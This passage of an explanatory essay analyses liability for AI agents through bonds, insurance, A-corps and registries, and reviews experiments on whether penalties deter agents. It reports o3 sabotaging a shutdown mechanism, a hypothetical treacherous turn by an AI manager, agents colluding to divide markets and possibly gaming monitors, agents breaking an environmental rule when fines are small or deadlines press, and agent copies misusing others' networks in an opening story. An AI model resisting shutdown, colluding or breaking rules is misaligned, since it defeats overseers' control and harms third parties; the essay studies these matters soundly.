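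The assumption that the verifier never makes mistakes is more important. Suppose the cover is $100,000, each escalation bond is $5,000 and the verifier charges $1,000. A dishonest user who wins gains $105,000, and one who loses pays $6,000. False claims are then profitable on average if the verifier accepts more than 5.4 per cent of them. VAI's false-alarm rate was 6.7 per cent. Raising the bonds to about $6,700 would remove the profit at that rate, but would also make honest claims harder for poor users to pursue.

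The model also assumes that misconduct always causes a loss, but carelessness usually doesn't. An operator that skips the precaution saves $2,000 and causes only four extra losses in every 100 jobs. The deductible and future business together therefore have to be worth at least $50,000 ($2,000 ÷ 0.04), rather than the slightly more than $2,000 that one might infer from the formula. If C deposits its whole $10,000, it needs to expect another $40,000 from future business.

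The premium can solve this problem if the insurer knows whether C took the precaution. A fair premium equals the expected loss, so the precaution would cut the premium from $5,000 to $1,000. C would save $4,000 by spending $2,000, even though it is judgment-proof. If the insurer cannot tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and C loses that reason to take the precaution. The scheme therefore requires the insurer to have access to logs that record the precaution.

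C might still prefer to risk its $10,000 and go without insurance, so users or the market would have to require a policy. Hu and Chen let users require minimum cover and particular insurers. They leave several problems open, including insured agents taking more risks, collusion between insurers and agents, and failures that affect many agents at once because the agents share a model.

### Harms larger than the bond

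The scheme in *Resourced Authority* uses the bond as a limit on liability. People affected by an agent contribute money for or against letting it run. If support is broad enough, the deployer (the company that runs the agent) receives a licence for a limited amount of computing power. The deployer also posts a bond and loses all of it if an authorised run causes verified harm. The money goes to harmed people who had objected to the agent, although the paper calls the bond "burned".

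The deployer can lose no more than the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, and faces uncapped outside liability only if the agent leaves them. Chandra and colleagues intend this safe harbour to encourage companies to accept the scheme, and would grant it only where hardware can confirm that the agent stayed within its limits.

The penalty does not depend on how much harm the agent caused. A deployer with a $100,000 bond loses $100,000 whether the harm is $5,000 or $2 million, and in the second case the victims are left $1.9 million short. The owner of the deleted records in the three-firm case would receive nothing unless it had already contributed money against the agent, which it may never have heard of. Outside the authorised limits, "uncapped" liability has little effect on a firm such as C, which lacks the assets to pay a judgment.

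Chandra and colleagues reply that their scheme is not meant for catastrophic or irreversible harm, which a separate safety ceiling has to prevent. They recommend it for agents with a defined community and mostly reversible effects, such as one that allocates a city's electricity, and not for general-purpose chatbots. Recourse also excludes harm without a credible limit, and ARS underwriters pay only up to the policy limit. Stating these limits is honest, but they leave the largest losses to the courts and conventional insurers.

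### Insurers' data and exclusions

Nobody has good estimates of how often agents cause losses. Hua, Peng and colleagues identified this problem in ARS, and conventional insurers have it too. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that companies still do not clearly assign, price or transfer losses caused by agents. They propose basing insurance on the traces that agents leave when they work.

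*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes what happens if insurers cannot tell good risks from bad ones. Suppose half of all operators take the $2,000 precaution and the others do not. The fair premium is $1,000 for the careful operators and $5,000 for the rest, but an insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone $3,000. Careful operators would then pay three times their expected loss, so some would leave. The insurer would have to raise its premium towards $5,000, which would drive out more careful operators.

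Insurers can test agents before they offer cover. Klaimee, a start-up, says it scans public data, asks the customer 30 questions about how it governs its agent, and runs more than 100 probes for problems such as leaked data and malicious instructions. It promises a result within 24 hours.

A hundred probes cannot measure rare failures well. An agent that fails once in 100 jobs has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 similar tests, and one that fails once in 1,000 jobs has a 90 per cent chance. Both could get a perfect score, although the fair premium per job for a $100,000 loss is $1,000 for the first and $100 for the second. Attack probes also differ from ordinary work, and a model update can make old results useless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that audits and common standards will help insurers choose their customers, and notes that insurers can also enforce minimum standards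 by refusing to cover anyone who falls below them.

Companies may already have some cover through ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, which insurers call silent coverage. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that insurers' exposure to agents was still largely unpriced and that exclusions were growing. It also warned that agents seem to be gaining capabilities faster than reliability, which makes them harder to insure. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* reports that the insurers AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard corporate policies. Specialist policies exist but are at an early stage and not widely available.

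A market of agents therefore gains little from a rule that merely requires operators to carry liability insurance. C could satisfy it with a standard policy that excludes everything its agent does. The market would have to require a policy that expressly covers the acts of AI agents, check its limits and exclusions, and check them again when C renews.

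## Corporations run by AI agents

An insurance policy for firm C's agent is useful only if people can tell that agent from others. This is easy if C runs one program on one server, but much harder if the program makes 17 copies of itself for a job, uses models from other companies and deletes the copies an hour later. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law cannot govern AI agents until it can tell them apart. To make this possible, they propose a new kind of company called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is owned by humans and run by AI agents.

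Bonds and insurance set in advance what somebody will pay, but Arbel and colleagues propose almost no rules about which agent inside an A-corp should bear a loss. They expect the agents that manage the A-corp to develop their own controls, because they would lose money and computing power if they were careless.

### Why AI agents are hard to count

The article opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. The Qwen agents consult a network-mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The logs show that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the routing. Nobody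 admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

The law usually identifies a wrongdoer by a body, which stays in one piece between the act and the trial. AI agents have no such body, and a single conversation can run on chips in several countries. Arbel and colleagues describe several further difficulties:

- Copies start out identical and then diverge as they receive different instructions, so neither has a better claim to be the original.
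- One task can go to dozens of instances, which might count as one agent or as dozens.
- Models from different companies can work together so closely that they act as one.
- An agent can keep its name while its operator replaces the model, the instructions and the memory.
- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its code, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

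Arbel and colleagues therefore count agents by their goals. They define an agent as any collection of models and instances that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. The idea comes from theories of personal identity, beginning with John Locke's, that rely on psychology instead of the body. The definition requires only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal, not consciousness.

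### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human principal, so that legal authorities can find the people who made or used the agent. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who is behind an account. The digital collar that Weinstock's team proposed for stray agents would provide thin identity. Many users would rather do without it, since they cannot be sued over an agent that nobody can trace to them.

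Thick identity means identifying a lasting AI actor with coherent goals, so that the law can sanction the actor itself. To explain why this is necessary, the article gives the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart may have been careless in hiring him, but often it could not have known what he planned, whereas he knew and could have chosen not to kill. Similarly, an operator often cannot know what its AI agent will do, because checking every decision would cost more than the agent is worth.

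In theory, a penalty could influence an agent by making its goals harder to achieve, though whether it does so in practice is an empirical question. The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, and Anna gets the blame for everything, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty keeps the proceeds, so the law has to punish both.

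The law therefore has to group agents by their goals. Penalties fall on the wrong agents if it groups together those with different goals, and agents that share the same goals can evade penalties if it treats each one separately.

### How an A-corp works

An A-corp is a legal person, like an ordinary company. It can own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued. It continues to exist after every agent in it has gone. Its human owners must disclose their identities, which many American states do not require of a limited liability company. A change of ownership takes effect only once it appears in a public record.

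An A-corp acts through a digital certificate, whereas an ordinary company acts through people whom the law can identify. The A-corp's owner gives a managing agent a private cryptographic key, and whoever holds the key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers and revoke them at any time. In the home-internet story, one copy of Claude might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings to give advice, and the Qwens could only list nearby routers.

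A public registry would hold each A-corp's ownership details and public keys. A seller's software could check a credential against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The registry could also publish the limits of each agent's authority, such as a $10,000 cap or an expiry date, and a deal outside those limits would fail the check. That would prevent many disputes about apparent authority.

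Anything an agent does under the A-corp's identity counts as the A-corp's act. The A-corp cannot argue in its defence that a subagent exceeded its instructions, because the law doesn't recognise the subagent as a separate actor. This could change the result in the three-firm case, since a manager can also issue tokens to other A-corps. If C's agent deleted the records with a token that traced back to A's key, the deletion would apparently be A's act, and the outsider could claim the whole $100,000 from A. The article does not explain what happens if C's agent also presented its own A-corp's credentials.

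The certificate works better for contracts than for wrongs. A bank can refuse to pay without a signature, but an agent needs no signature to log in to a router that still has its default password. Arbel and colleagues write that, without the certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". Taken literally, this would excuse the A-corp in their opening story, where the offence was logging in to other people's networks. A legislature would need to add that an A-corp is liable for the unsigned acts of any agent it has admitted, and the logs would have to cover those acts too.

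Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so that an owner normally loses only what it invested. They think that making an owner pay for harm it could not have prevented deters nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. Owners would still be personally liable for ordering a wrongful act or for carelessly creating a harmful system. Courts could also ignore the A-corp's separate existence and make its owners pay its debts, known as "piercing the corporate veil", if an owner mixed the A-corp's money with its own, used the A-corp for fraud or gave it too little capital. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if experience showed it was needed.

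### Managers with something to lose

An A-corp has thick identity only if the agents in it act on a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to come about in two ways, and the first depends on what they call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money, permissions and above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If the A-corp owns these resources, the argument proceeds as follows:

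1. When the A-corp commits a wrong or breaks a contract, it loses resources, and its manager can achieve less.
2. A subagent with different goals could waste the resources or commit a wrong for which the A-corp would have to pay. The manager would have no legal claim against it.
3. The manager therefore gives broad powers only to agents that share its goals. It gives others narrow powers and monitors them.
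4. The A-corp as a whole comes to pursue the manager's goals, so the law can treat it as a single agent.

Suppose the manager is a copy of Claude with instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might at first let the other copy only look up the price of a car to the airport. The other copy has a reason to accept, because it can do nothing without an A-corp's resources. In return, the manager could even let it use some computing power for its own purposes.

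This argument assumes that the manager's goals outlast the job. An agent that exists only to make one booking has nothing to lose if a court fines the A-corp a year later. The argument is much stronger for the agents Arbel and colleagues are writing about, which run for long periods with little supervision, than for the short-lived helpers in their opening story.

The manager must also be able to recognise agents that share its goals. Arbel and colleagues cite early research in which models could report some of their own internal states, and a model that knows its own goals can infer those of an exact copy. They admit that this self-knowledge reveals little about other companies' models. The inference may be unreliable even for copies, because a malicious web page can make a copy start pursuing an attacker's goals halfway through a job.

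The resources have to stay in the A-corp as well, but its owners can withdraw them. The article notes in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues reply that a sensible owner might let a successful manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But limited liability gives an owner who expects trouble a reason to leave almost nothing in the A-corp, because later victims usually can't recover money the owner has already withdrawn.

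Even if all these assumptions hold, the manager protects the A-corp, and it protects outsiders only to the extent that harming them would cost the A-corp money. If a subagent skips a $2,000 precaution, the A-corp saves that money, and the manager will object only if the expected liability from skipping it is more than $2,000.

### Letting bad A-corps fail

Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agents, but Arbel and colleagues think selection will favour A-corps whose agents have compatible goals. If two agents with rival goals both have broad powers, each will hurry to spend the A-corp's money before the other does, until the A-corp runs out of computing power and "dies". They expect AI companies to build better managers and users to learn which ones to choose.

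Failure of this kind could be quick, since two agents can empty a bank account in minutes, and the owner bears most of the loss. Harm to outsiders takes much longer to affect the A-corp, because a victim has to notice the loss, trace it and win a claim. Until then, the A-corp may look very successful.

Selection would involve losses even without this delay. Suppose 1,000 A-corps start with $10,000 each and do risky jobs like those in the earlier calculations. Half take the $2,000 precaution, so they have a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 loss on each job. The others have a 5 per cent chance. Any loss bankrupts an A-corp immediately.

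| After 20 jobs each | Careful A-corps | Careless A-corps |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 500 |
| Survived | 409 | 179 |
| Caused a loss and failed | 91 | 321 |

Selection has raised the proportion of careful A-corps from 50 to about 70 per cent, but this took 412 accidents. The accidents cost the victims $41.2 million, of which the failed A-corps could pay only $4.1 million. If victims needed six months to win their claims, the careless A-corps would keep operating in the meantime.

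The calculation also favors the careful A-corps by assuming that they can afford their precautions. Twenty precautions cost $40,000, four times what each A-corp started with, so the careful A-corps have to charge more than their careless rivals. If customers can't tell the two groups apart, the careful ones may go out of business first.

Selection rewards staying solvent. An A-corp whose managers had organised it efficiently around fraud would be coherent and could do well until someone caught it. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for a ban on companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues answer that registration would expose agents that now act anonymously. They would control access to American markets and computing power to stop A-corps from moving to the most permissive country. This is a good defence of the registry,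 but it doesn't show that lawful A-corps would outlast unlawful ones.

Selection also works only if failed A-corps are not replaced by identical ones, but an owner can start a new A-corp with the same model, the same instructions and another $10,000. And because selection works by trial and error, it is unsuited to preventing disasters that must not happen even once. The article lists "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the objections it will address, but it never returns to them.

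### Groups that act as one agent

The A-corp treats many agents as one for legal purposes, but some researchers think a group of agents could in fact be a single agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents can form group agents, as people do in corporations, and that the group might do things none of its members could do alone. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group agent can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members.

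This can happen even in a group of three agents. Suppose they have to decide whether to delete a file, and the rule is to delete it only if it is old and belongs to the client.

| | Is it old? | Is it the client's? | Should the group delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the two facts and then applies the rule, it deletes the file, although two of its three members would have kept it. All three accepted the rule and wanted to follow it. If the file belonged to someone else, the first and third agents were mistaken, but the third would still have kept it. It would be difficult to say how much of the loss each agent should bear.

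Corporate law does not need to answer that because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, it can hold a company responsible for wrongdoing inside it even if nobody can identify the employee at fault. This is a good precedent for groups of AI agents, where *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that a "problem of many hands" will make accountability hard to track. The victim claims from the group, which then has a reason to fix its procedures. In the example, the fault lies partly in the voting method. A penalty would help only if someone in the A-corp could recognise this and change the method, which carefully choosing like-minded subagents would not achieve.

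A group agent can also span more than one company. *Distributional AGI Safety* focuses mainly on groups that emerge across a network of agents, possibly without a central organiser and without anyone noticing at first. Copies of one model could manage a thousand separate A-corps and pursue the same goal in all of them, like the twins who are content if either one succeeds. If a court confiscated everything one A-corp owned, the other 999 would still pursue that goal.

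Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern agents whether or not they care about their copies, as long as the copies are in the same A-corp. Neither of their mechanisms ensures this. Watchful managers and bankruptcies may make each A-corp coherent, but they don't prevent two A-corps from having the same goals.

The article cites evidence that some models may treat their copies as themselves. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This is slight evidence about goals, since a change of wording can affect a model for many reasons. But if some models do treat their copies as themselves, the scheme has a serious gap.

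*Distributional AGI Safety* would rely less on penalties and proposes markets separate from the open internet and the financial system, with a person checking an agent's outputs before they affect the real world. These controls would prevent some harms that an A-corp could only pay for afterwards, but they would also remove much of the independence that A-corps are supposed to make safe.

### Liability rules that nobody writes

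Arbel and colleagues' design implies answers to the eight questions that any liability regime has to address, though they do not work through the questions. The law sets the answers for outsiders, and the A-corp's manager sets those that apply inside it.

| Question | Towards outsiders | Inside the A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable? | The A-corp, and sometimes its owners | Any agent the manager chooses to sanction |
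| For what duty? | The duties in ordinary law | To stay within its token and serve the manager's goals |
| By what standard? | The standards in ordinary law | Whatever satisfies the manager |
| On what evidence? | Signatures and the registry | Signatures and the manager's own monitoring |
| In what shares? | The A-corp owes the whole loss | No fixed shares |
| Out of what assets? | The A-corp's property, with no stated minimum | Permissions and computing power, since subagents own nothing |
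| Before whom? | A court | The manager, with no appeal |
| With what effect on outsiders? | Published limits on authority bind anyone who deals with the A-corp | None |

The main advantage of this arrangement is that a victim doesn't have to find out which of 40 agents made the mistake. If A, B and C's agents all worked inside one A-corp with $1,040,000, the owner of the deleted records could collect $100,000 without proving anyone's share of the fault.

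But the firms would probably not pool their agents like that, because Firm A could lose its $1 million through the mistakes of C's agent. If each firm kept its own A-corp, the three A-corps would again face the questions about shares, evidence and contribution, and no manager would have authority over the whole chain. The A-corps would still need written rules such as liability firebreaks or signed obligations.

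Unwritten rules are also hard for outsiders to assess. An insurer can read a written rule that revokes an agent's access after one unauthorised deletion, but it can't easily predict what a manager will decide next month, particularly if the owner replaces the model in the meantime. A market could require each A-corp to publish its rules on delegation and its response to breaches. Managers would then have less freedom to adapt them, and Arbel and colleagues count on that freedom.

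The result also differs somewhat from the Wal-Mart example, which was meant to show that the law should be able to punish the employee as well as the company. In an A-corp, the law can reach only the company, and whether the subagent that caused the harm suffers any consequence depends on the manager.

### Werbach's registration scheme

Kevin Werbach also borrows from corporate law, but he writes more of the regime down. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register of AI agents with three tiers:

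1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
2. Standard registration makes it what he calls a "legal-governance object", with defined attributes and some legal protections that encourage people to register.
3. Full registration requires a surety bond, which a smart contract holds, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

Like Arbel and colleagues, Werbach uses limited liability as an incentive and veil-piercing to enforce the rules. His scheme includes no prediction about how agents will organise themselves. It could therefore work even if agents ignored penalties, because the bond would still compensate victims up to its limit.

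He expects the register to give insurers the information they need, and the resulting market to sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration is enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to insist on a registered driver. Agents can also lie about their registration, and some of the firms they deal with would rather not check. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register before taking significant actions and require businesses to verify them, perhaps by making a business that failed to check jointly liable for the harm.

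The doubt is especially strong for Werbach's third tier. An operator that already has limited liability at the second tier has little reason to post a bond unless its customers demand one. Customers will demand protection for themselves, but they care less about protecting strangers, such as the owner of the deleted records.

The two schemes also differ in their technology. Werbach would run the register on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues think blockchains suit anonymous dealings without a government, whereas an A-corp is meant to tie agents to named owners so that a government can govern them. They do find a precedent in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations that run on blockchain software as legal entities.

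Recent papers support registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) includes registers for autonomous agents among its three main examples of the legal infrastructure that AI needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, then checking each act against digital contracts and current law while the agent is working. Such a check could stop firm C's agent before it deleted anything, whereas a bond or a lawsuit could only help afterwards. But somebody would have to turn the law into terms that software can apply, which is hard to do for a standard like "take reasonable care".

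### Objections to companies run by AI

Some critics will say that Arbel and colleagues treat software as a person. Penalties work on people because people feel fear and loss, and software may feel neither. The article uses words such as "want" only to describe behaviour. An agent that changes its route when one way becomes expensive is responding to a cost, whatever it does or doesn't feel. This is a fair reply to the philosophical objection, but it leaves open the practical objection that an agent might respond well to a slow server and badly to a small chance of a lawsuit.

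More alarmingly, an AI manager could behave well for years, gather resources and then turn against people once it is powerful enough. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps keep those resources where authorities can see and confiscate them, and that agents with a lawful way to prosper have less reason to rebel. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have an incentive to stop a rebel.

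Confiscation helps only if somebody detects the danger in time, and a court has no grounds to act while the manager is still waiting for an opportunity to rebel. The argument about other A-corps is better, but it assumes that they have different goals. If most of them run on the same model, they might join the rebellion.

The last objection the article answers is that A-corps could gradually take over the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone will receive the profits of automation even without A-corps, perhaps a handful of AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, tie their permitted size to their record, or require AI companies to train models in varied ways so that A-corps don't all have the same goals. Varied training would also help with the problem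 of identical managers.

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues replied in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agents are entering those systems anyway and that the law can control them better under registered names. They criticise the Argentine bill for making an automated company pay for harm without providing the registry, keys and ownership disclosure that a victim would need to find the company.

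The proposal deals with anonymity better than with power. Governments find the largest banks difficult to control even though everyone can identify them. The proposed taxes and limits on size would depend on politicians willing to impose them on companies whose human owners can vote, lobby and donate money.

### A-corps with too little money

Limited liability raises the judgment-proof problem again, because an A-corp with $10,000 has no more incentive than firm C to avoid a $100,000 claim. Owners could also create this problem deliberately by dividing one business among many A-corps.

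*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which the article cites, involved a similar arrangement. A man injured by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that a company's lack of money was not, by itself, a reason to make its owner pay. Arbel and colleagues list inadequate capital among the grounds for piercing the veil, but this case suggests that victims could not rely on it. They do urge courts to develop the rules on human responsibility "aggressively" for A-corps.

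In a footnote, they argue that AI agents will not set up a new A-corp for every task because each one would involve registration costs and capital, and dividing a business makes it harder to run. The earlier figures show roughly how large those costs would have to be. Suppose an owner has $100,000 and replaces whatever it loses.

| | One A-corp with $100,000 | Ten A-corps with $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
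| Precaution | $2,000 per job | None |
| Expected damages | $1,000 per job | $500 per job |
| Owner's expected cost | $3,000 per job | $500 per job |
| Victim recovers after a loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Dividing the business saves the owner $2,500 per job. An A-corp that skips the precaution causes a loss after 20 jobs on average, so it saves about $50,000 before the owner has to replace it. The division would be pointless only if registering each A-corp and running it separately added roughly that much in costs, which is far more than registering an ordinary company costs.

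Thick identity might solve this problem. If the A-corp goes bankrupt, a manager with lasting goals loses it and any future business. If that business is valuable enough to its goals, the manager may take the precaution even though the owner would not. But the owner chooses the manager and writes its instructions, so the owner could appoint one whose only goal is this month's profit, or promise the same agent a new A-corp after each bankruptcy.

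Financial rules would be more dependable. A legislature could require every A-corp to hold capital or insurance in proportion to the damage it might do, as Werbach's third tier partly does, and restrict dividends while claims are possible. It could also let victims claim against all the A-corps that have the same owner. In the example, a victim could then claim against the full $100,000, and the owner would no longer gain by dividing the business. The registry would make this rule workable by listing the owners, provided that they could not register A-corps in the names of friends or foreign companies.

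## Whether penalties change what agents do

Taking an A-corp's money compensates the victim, but it prevents the next loss only if somebody or something then acts differently. Suppose the market fines firm C $10,000 because its agent deleted the outsider's records. The fine could prevent further deletions through four channels:

- C's agent reads about the fine before its next job, works out that another one would obstruct its goal, and checks whose files it is deleting.
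- The model's developer retrains it on records of past sanctions, and the new version checks ownership as a matter of course.
- The market selects against careless agents, by barring them or bankrupting their operators, and more careful agents take over the work.
- The operator responds. C's staff add a test run, restrict the agent's access or switch to another model.

| Channel | Does the agent have to care about the penalty? | What else has to happen |
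|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in context | Yes | The agent learns of the penalty before it acts |
| Retraining | No | The developer collects the sanctions and trains on them |
| Selection | No | Penalised agents disappear faster than identical ones replace them |
| Operator's response | No | The operator has enough to lose and can control the agent |

An agent "cares" in this sense if the penalty obstructs one of its goals and it takes that into account. An instruction to maximise profit can supply the goal. But if C starts a new copy of its agent for every job and deletes it afterwards, the next copy will have no information about the fine unless C includes it in the instructions. Retraining avoids this problem because it changes every later copy, but C probably rents its model and cannot retrain it.

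### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether agents respond to penalties in context. In their simulation, two agents each run a firm that makes the same two products. Each round, the agents decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past results and keep notes between rounds. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that agents in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm taking over one product.

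The experiment compared three regimes:

- The ungoverned market had no rules on competition.
- In the "constitutional" market, every prompt contained a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned that production might be monitored, but there were no penalties.
- In the "institutional" market, one program looked for signs of market division and another applied a published scale of sanctions. A firm received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that diversified could regain good standing.

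The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against itself and against the other two, which gave six pairings and 90 runs per regime. The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were.

| | No rules | Written rules alone | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
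| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the mean tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and by 1.21 compared with written rules, both large effects. The tier fell in all six pairings. Written rules alone made little difference overall, but they raised the tier from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

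Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition for deterrence. A firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $300 a round and the market catches it 60 per cent of the time, the sanction has to cost at least $500. The formula for a minimum bond follows the same logic, except that here the agent does the calculation instead of its operator.

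The experiment doesn't show that the fines alone caused the improvement. The institutional notices also included each firm's current status, advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of clean rounds it still needed. The written rules provided no such feedback and also instructed each firm to maximise its own profit. The main comparison had no market with the same notices but no fines, which would have separated the two effects. The threat of penalties by itself seems to have been weak, because 81 of the 90 institutional runs still led to at least one warning or sanction.

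The monitoring program and the collusion tier also rely on the same two measures, specialisation and concentration, so two firms that shared both products evenly but held back output to raise prices could get a low tier. Lower profits suggest the firms did compete more, but fines account for part of the drop in profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

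### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also make an agent less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend suppliers in a company's Slack workspace. For purchases over $1,000, an environmental regulation required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

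The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the prompt said about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. The small fine, $2,400, was paired with an "unlikely" audit, the medium fine, $4,800, with a "possible" audit, and the large fine, $7,200, with a "likely" audit. The table shows how often five of the models complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command.

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small fine |
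|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

A company that cared only about money would break the rule here, because the small fine of $2,400 cancels the saving only if an audit is certain. The medium fine cancels it if the chance of an audit is 50 per cent, and the large fine if the chance is 33 per cent. With the large fine, Gemini returned to 100 per cent compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare the small fine's effect with Gneezy and Rustichini's finding that parents collected their children late from day care more often once there was a fine for it.

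The paper overstates how general this effect is when it reports a substantial fall across all models. Under the command, five of the 12 models still complied every time, and another four fell by 12 percentage points or less, a drop that could be chance with 25 trials. The effect was stronger when the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed. With that wording, the small fine cut compliance from 93 to 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 per cent for Grok.

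The company would pay the fine, so these agents were weighing a loss to their principal. This is useful for a liability regime because an agent may respond to penalties without owning anything. But a bond too small to deter the operator could make the agent behave worse if the operator mentions the amount in its instructions.

Written rules worked much better here than in the simulated market. Ten of the 12 models obeyed the command every time when no fine was mentioned. This is probably because an agent can check in one step whether a supplier has a certificate, whereas market division develops over many rounds and follows from an instruction to maximise profit.

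News of a penalty had a larger effect than the penalty itself. Under the small fine, compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent in Grok and from 12 to 80 per cent in Gemini when the models were told that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in two models. A market could therefore give its agents a plain command and examples of enforcement, and give the exact penalties only to operators and insurers, who need them to price the risk.

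None of this held up well under time pressure. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the prompt combined neutral wording with the small fine, none of the 12 models complied with the law more than 9 per cent of the time. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked, but only Qwen 3.5 recovered fully. They recommend sending rushed requests to a human reviewer, which the operator has to arrange.

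### Agents that can punish one another

Members of a market could also enforce its rules themselves. Economists study this with public-goods games, in which each player does best by keeping their money but the group does best if everyone contributes. Human players typically contribute less as the game goes on unless they can pay to punish free riders.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with groups of seven agents for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so in a full group a contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents chose between a group without sanctions and one where they could spend a token to take three from another member or give that member one.

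| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama matched the human contributions while hardly punishing anyone, so its cooperation is not evidence that punishment works. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly contributed less. o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions and wrote that free riding was the best strategy there. Similarly, if operators can leave a market, the agents most in need of penalties may go somewhere without them.

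The o3-mini result comes from a single run, but it shows how punishment can waste money. The agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared the same game with and without a punishment stage. The players were groups of four agents running on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In human groups, the chance to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the agents' groups, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

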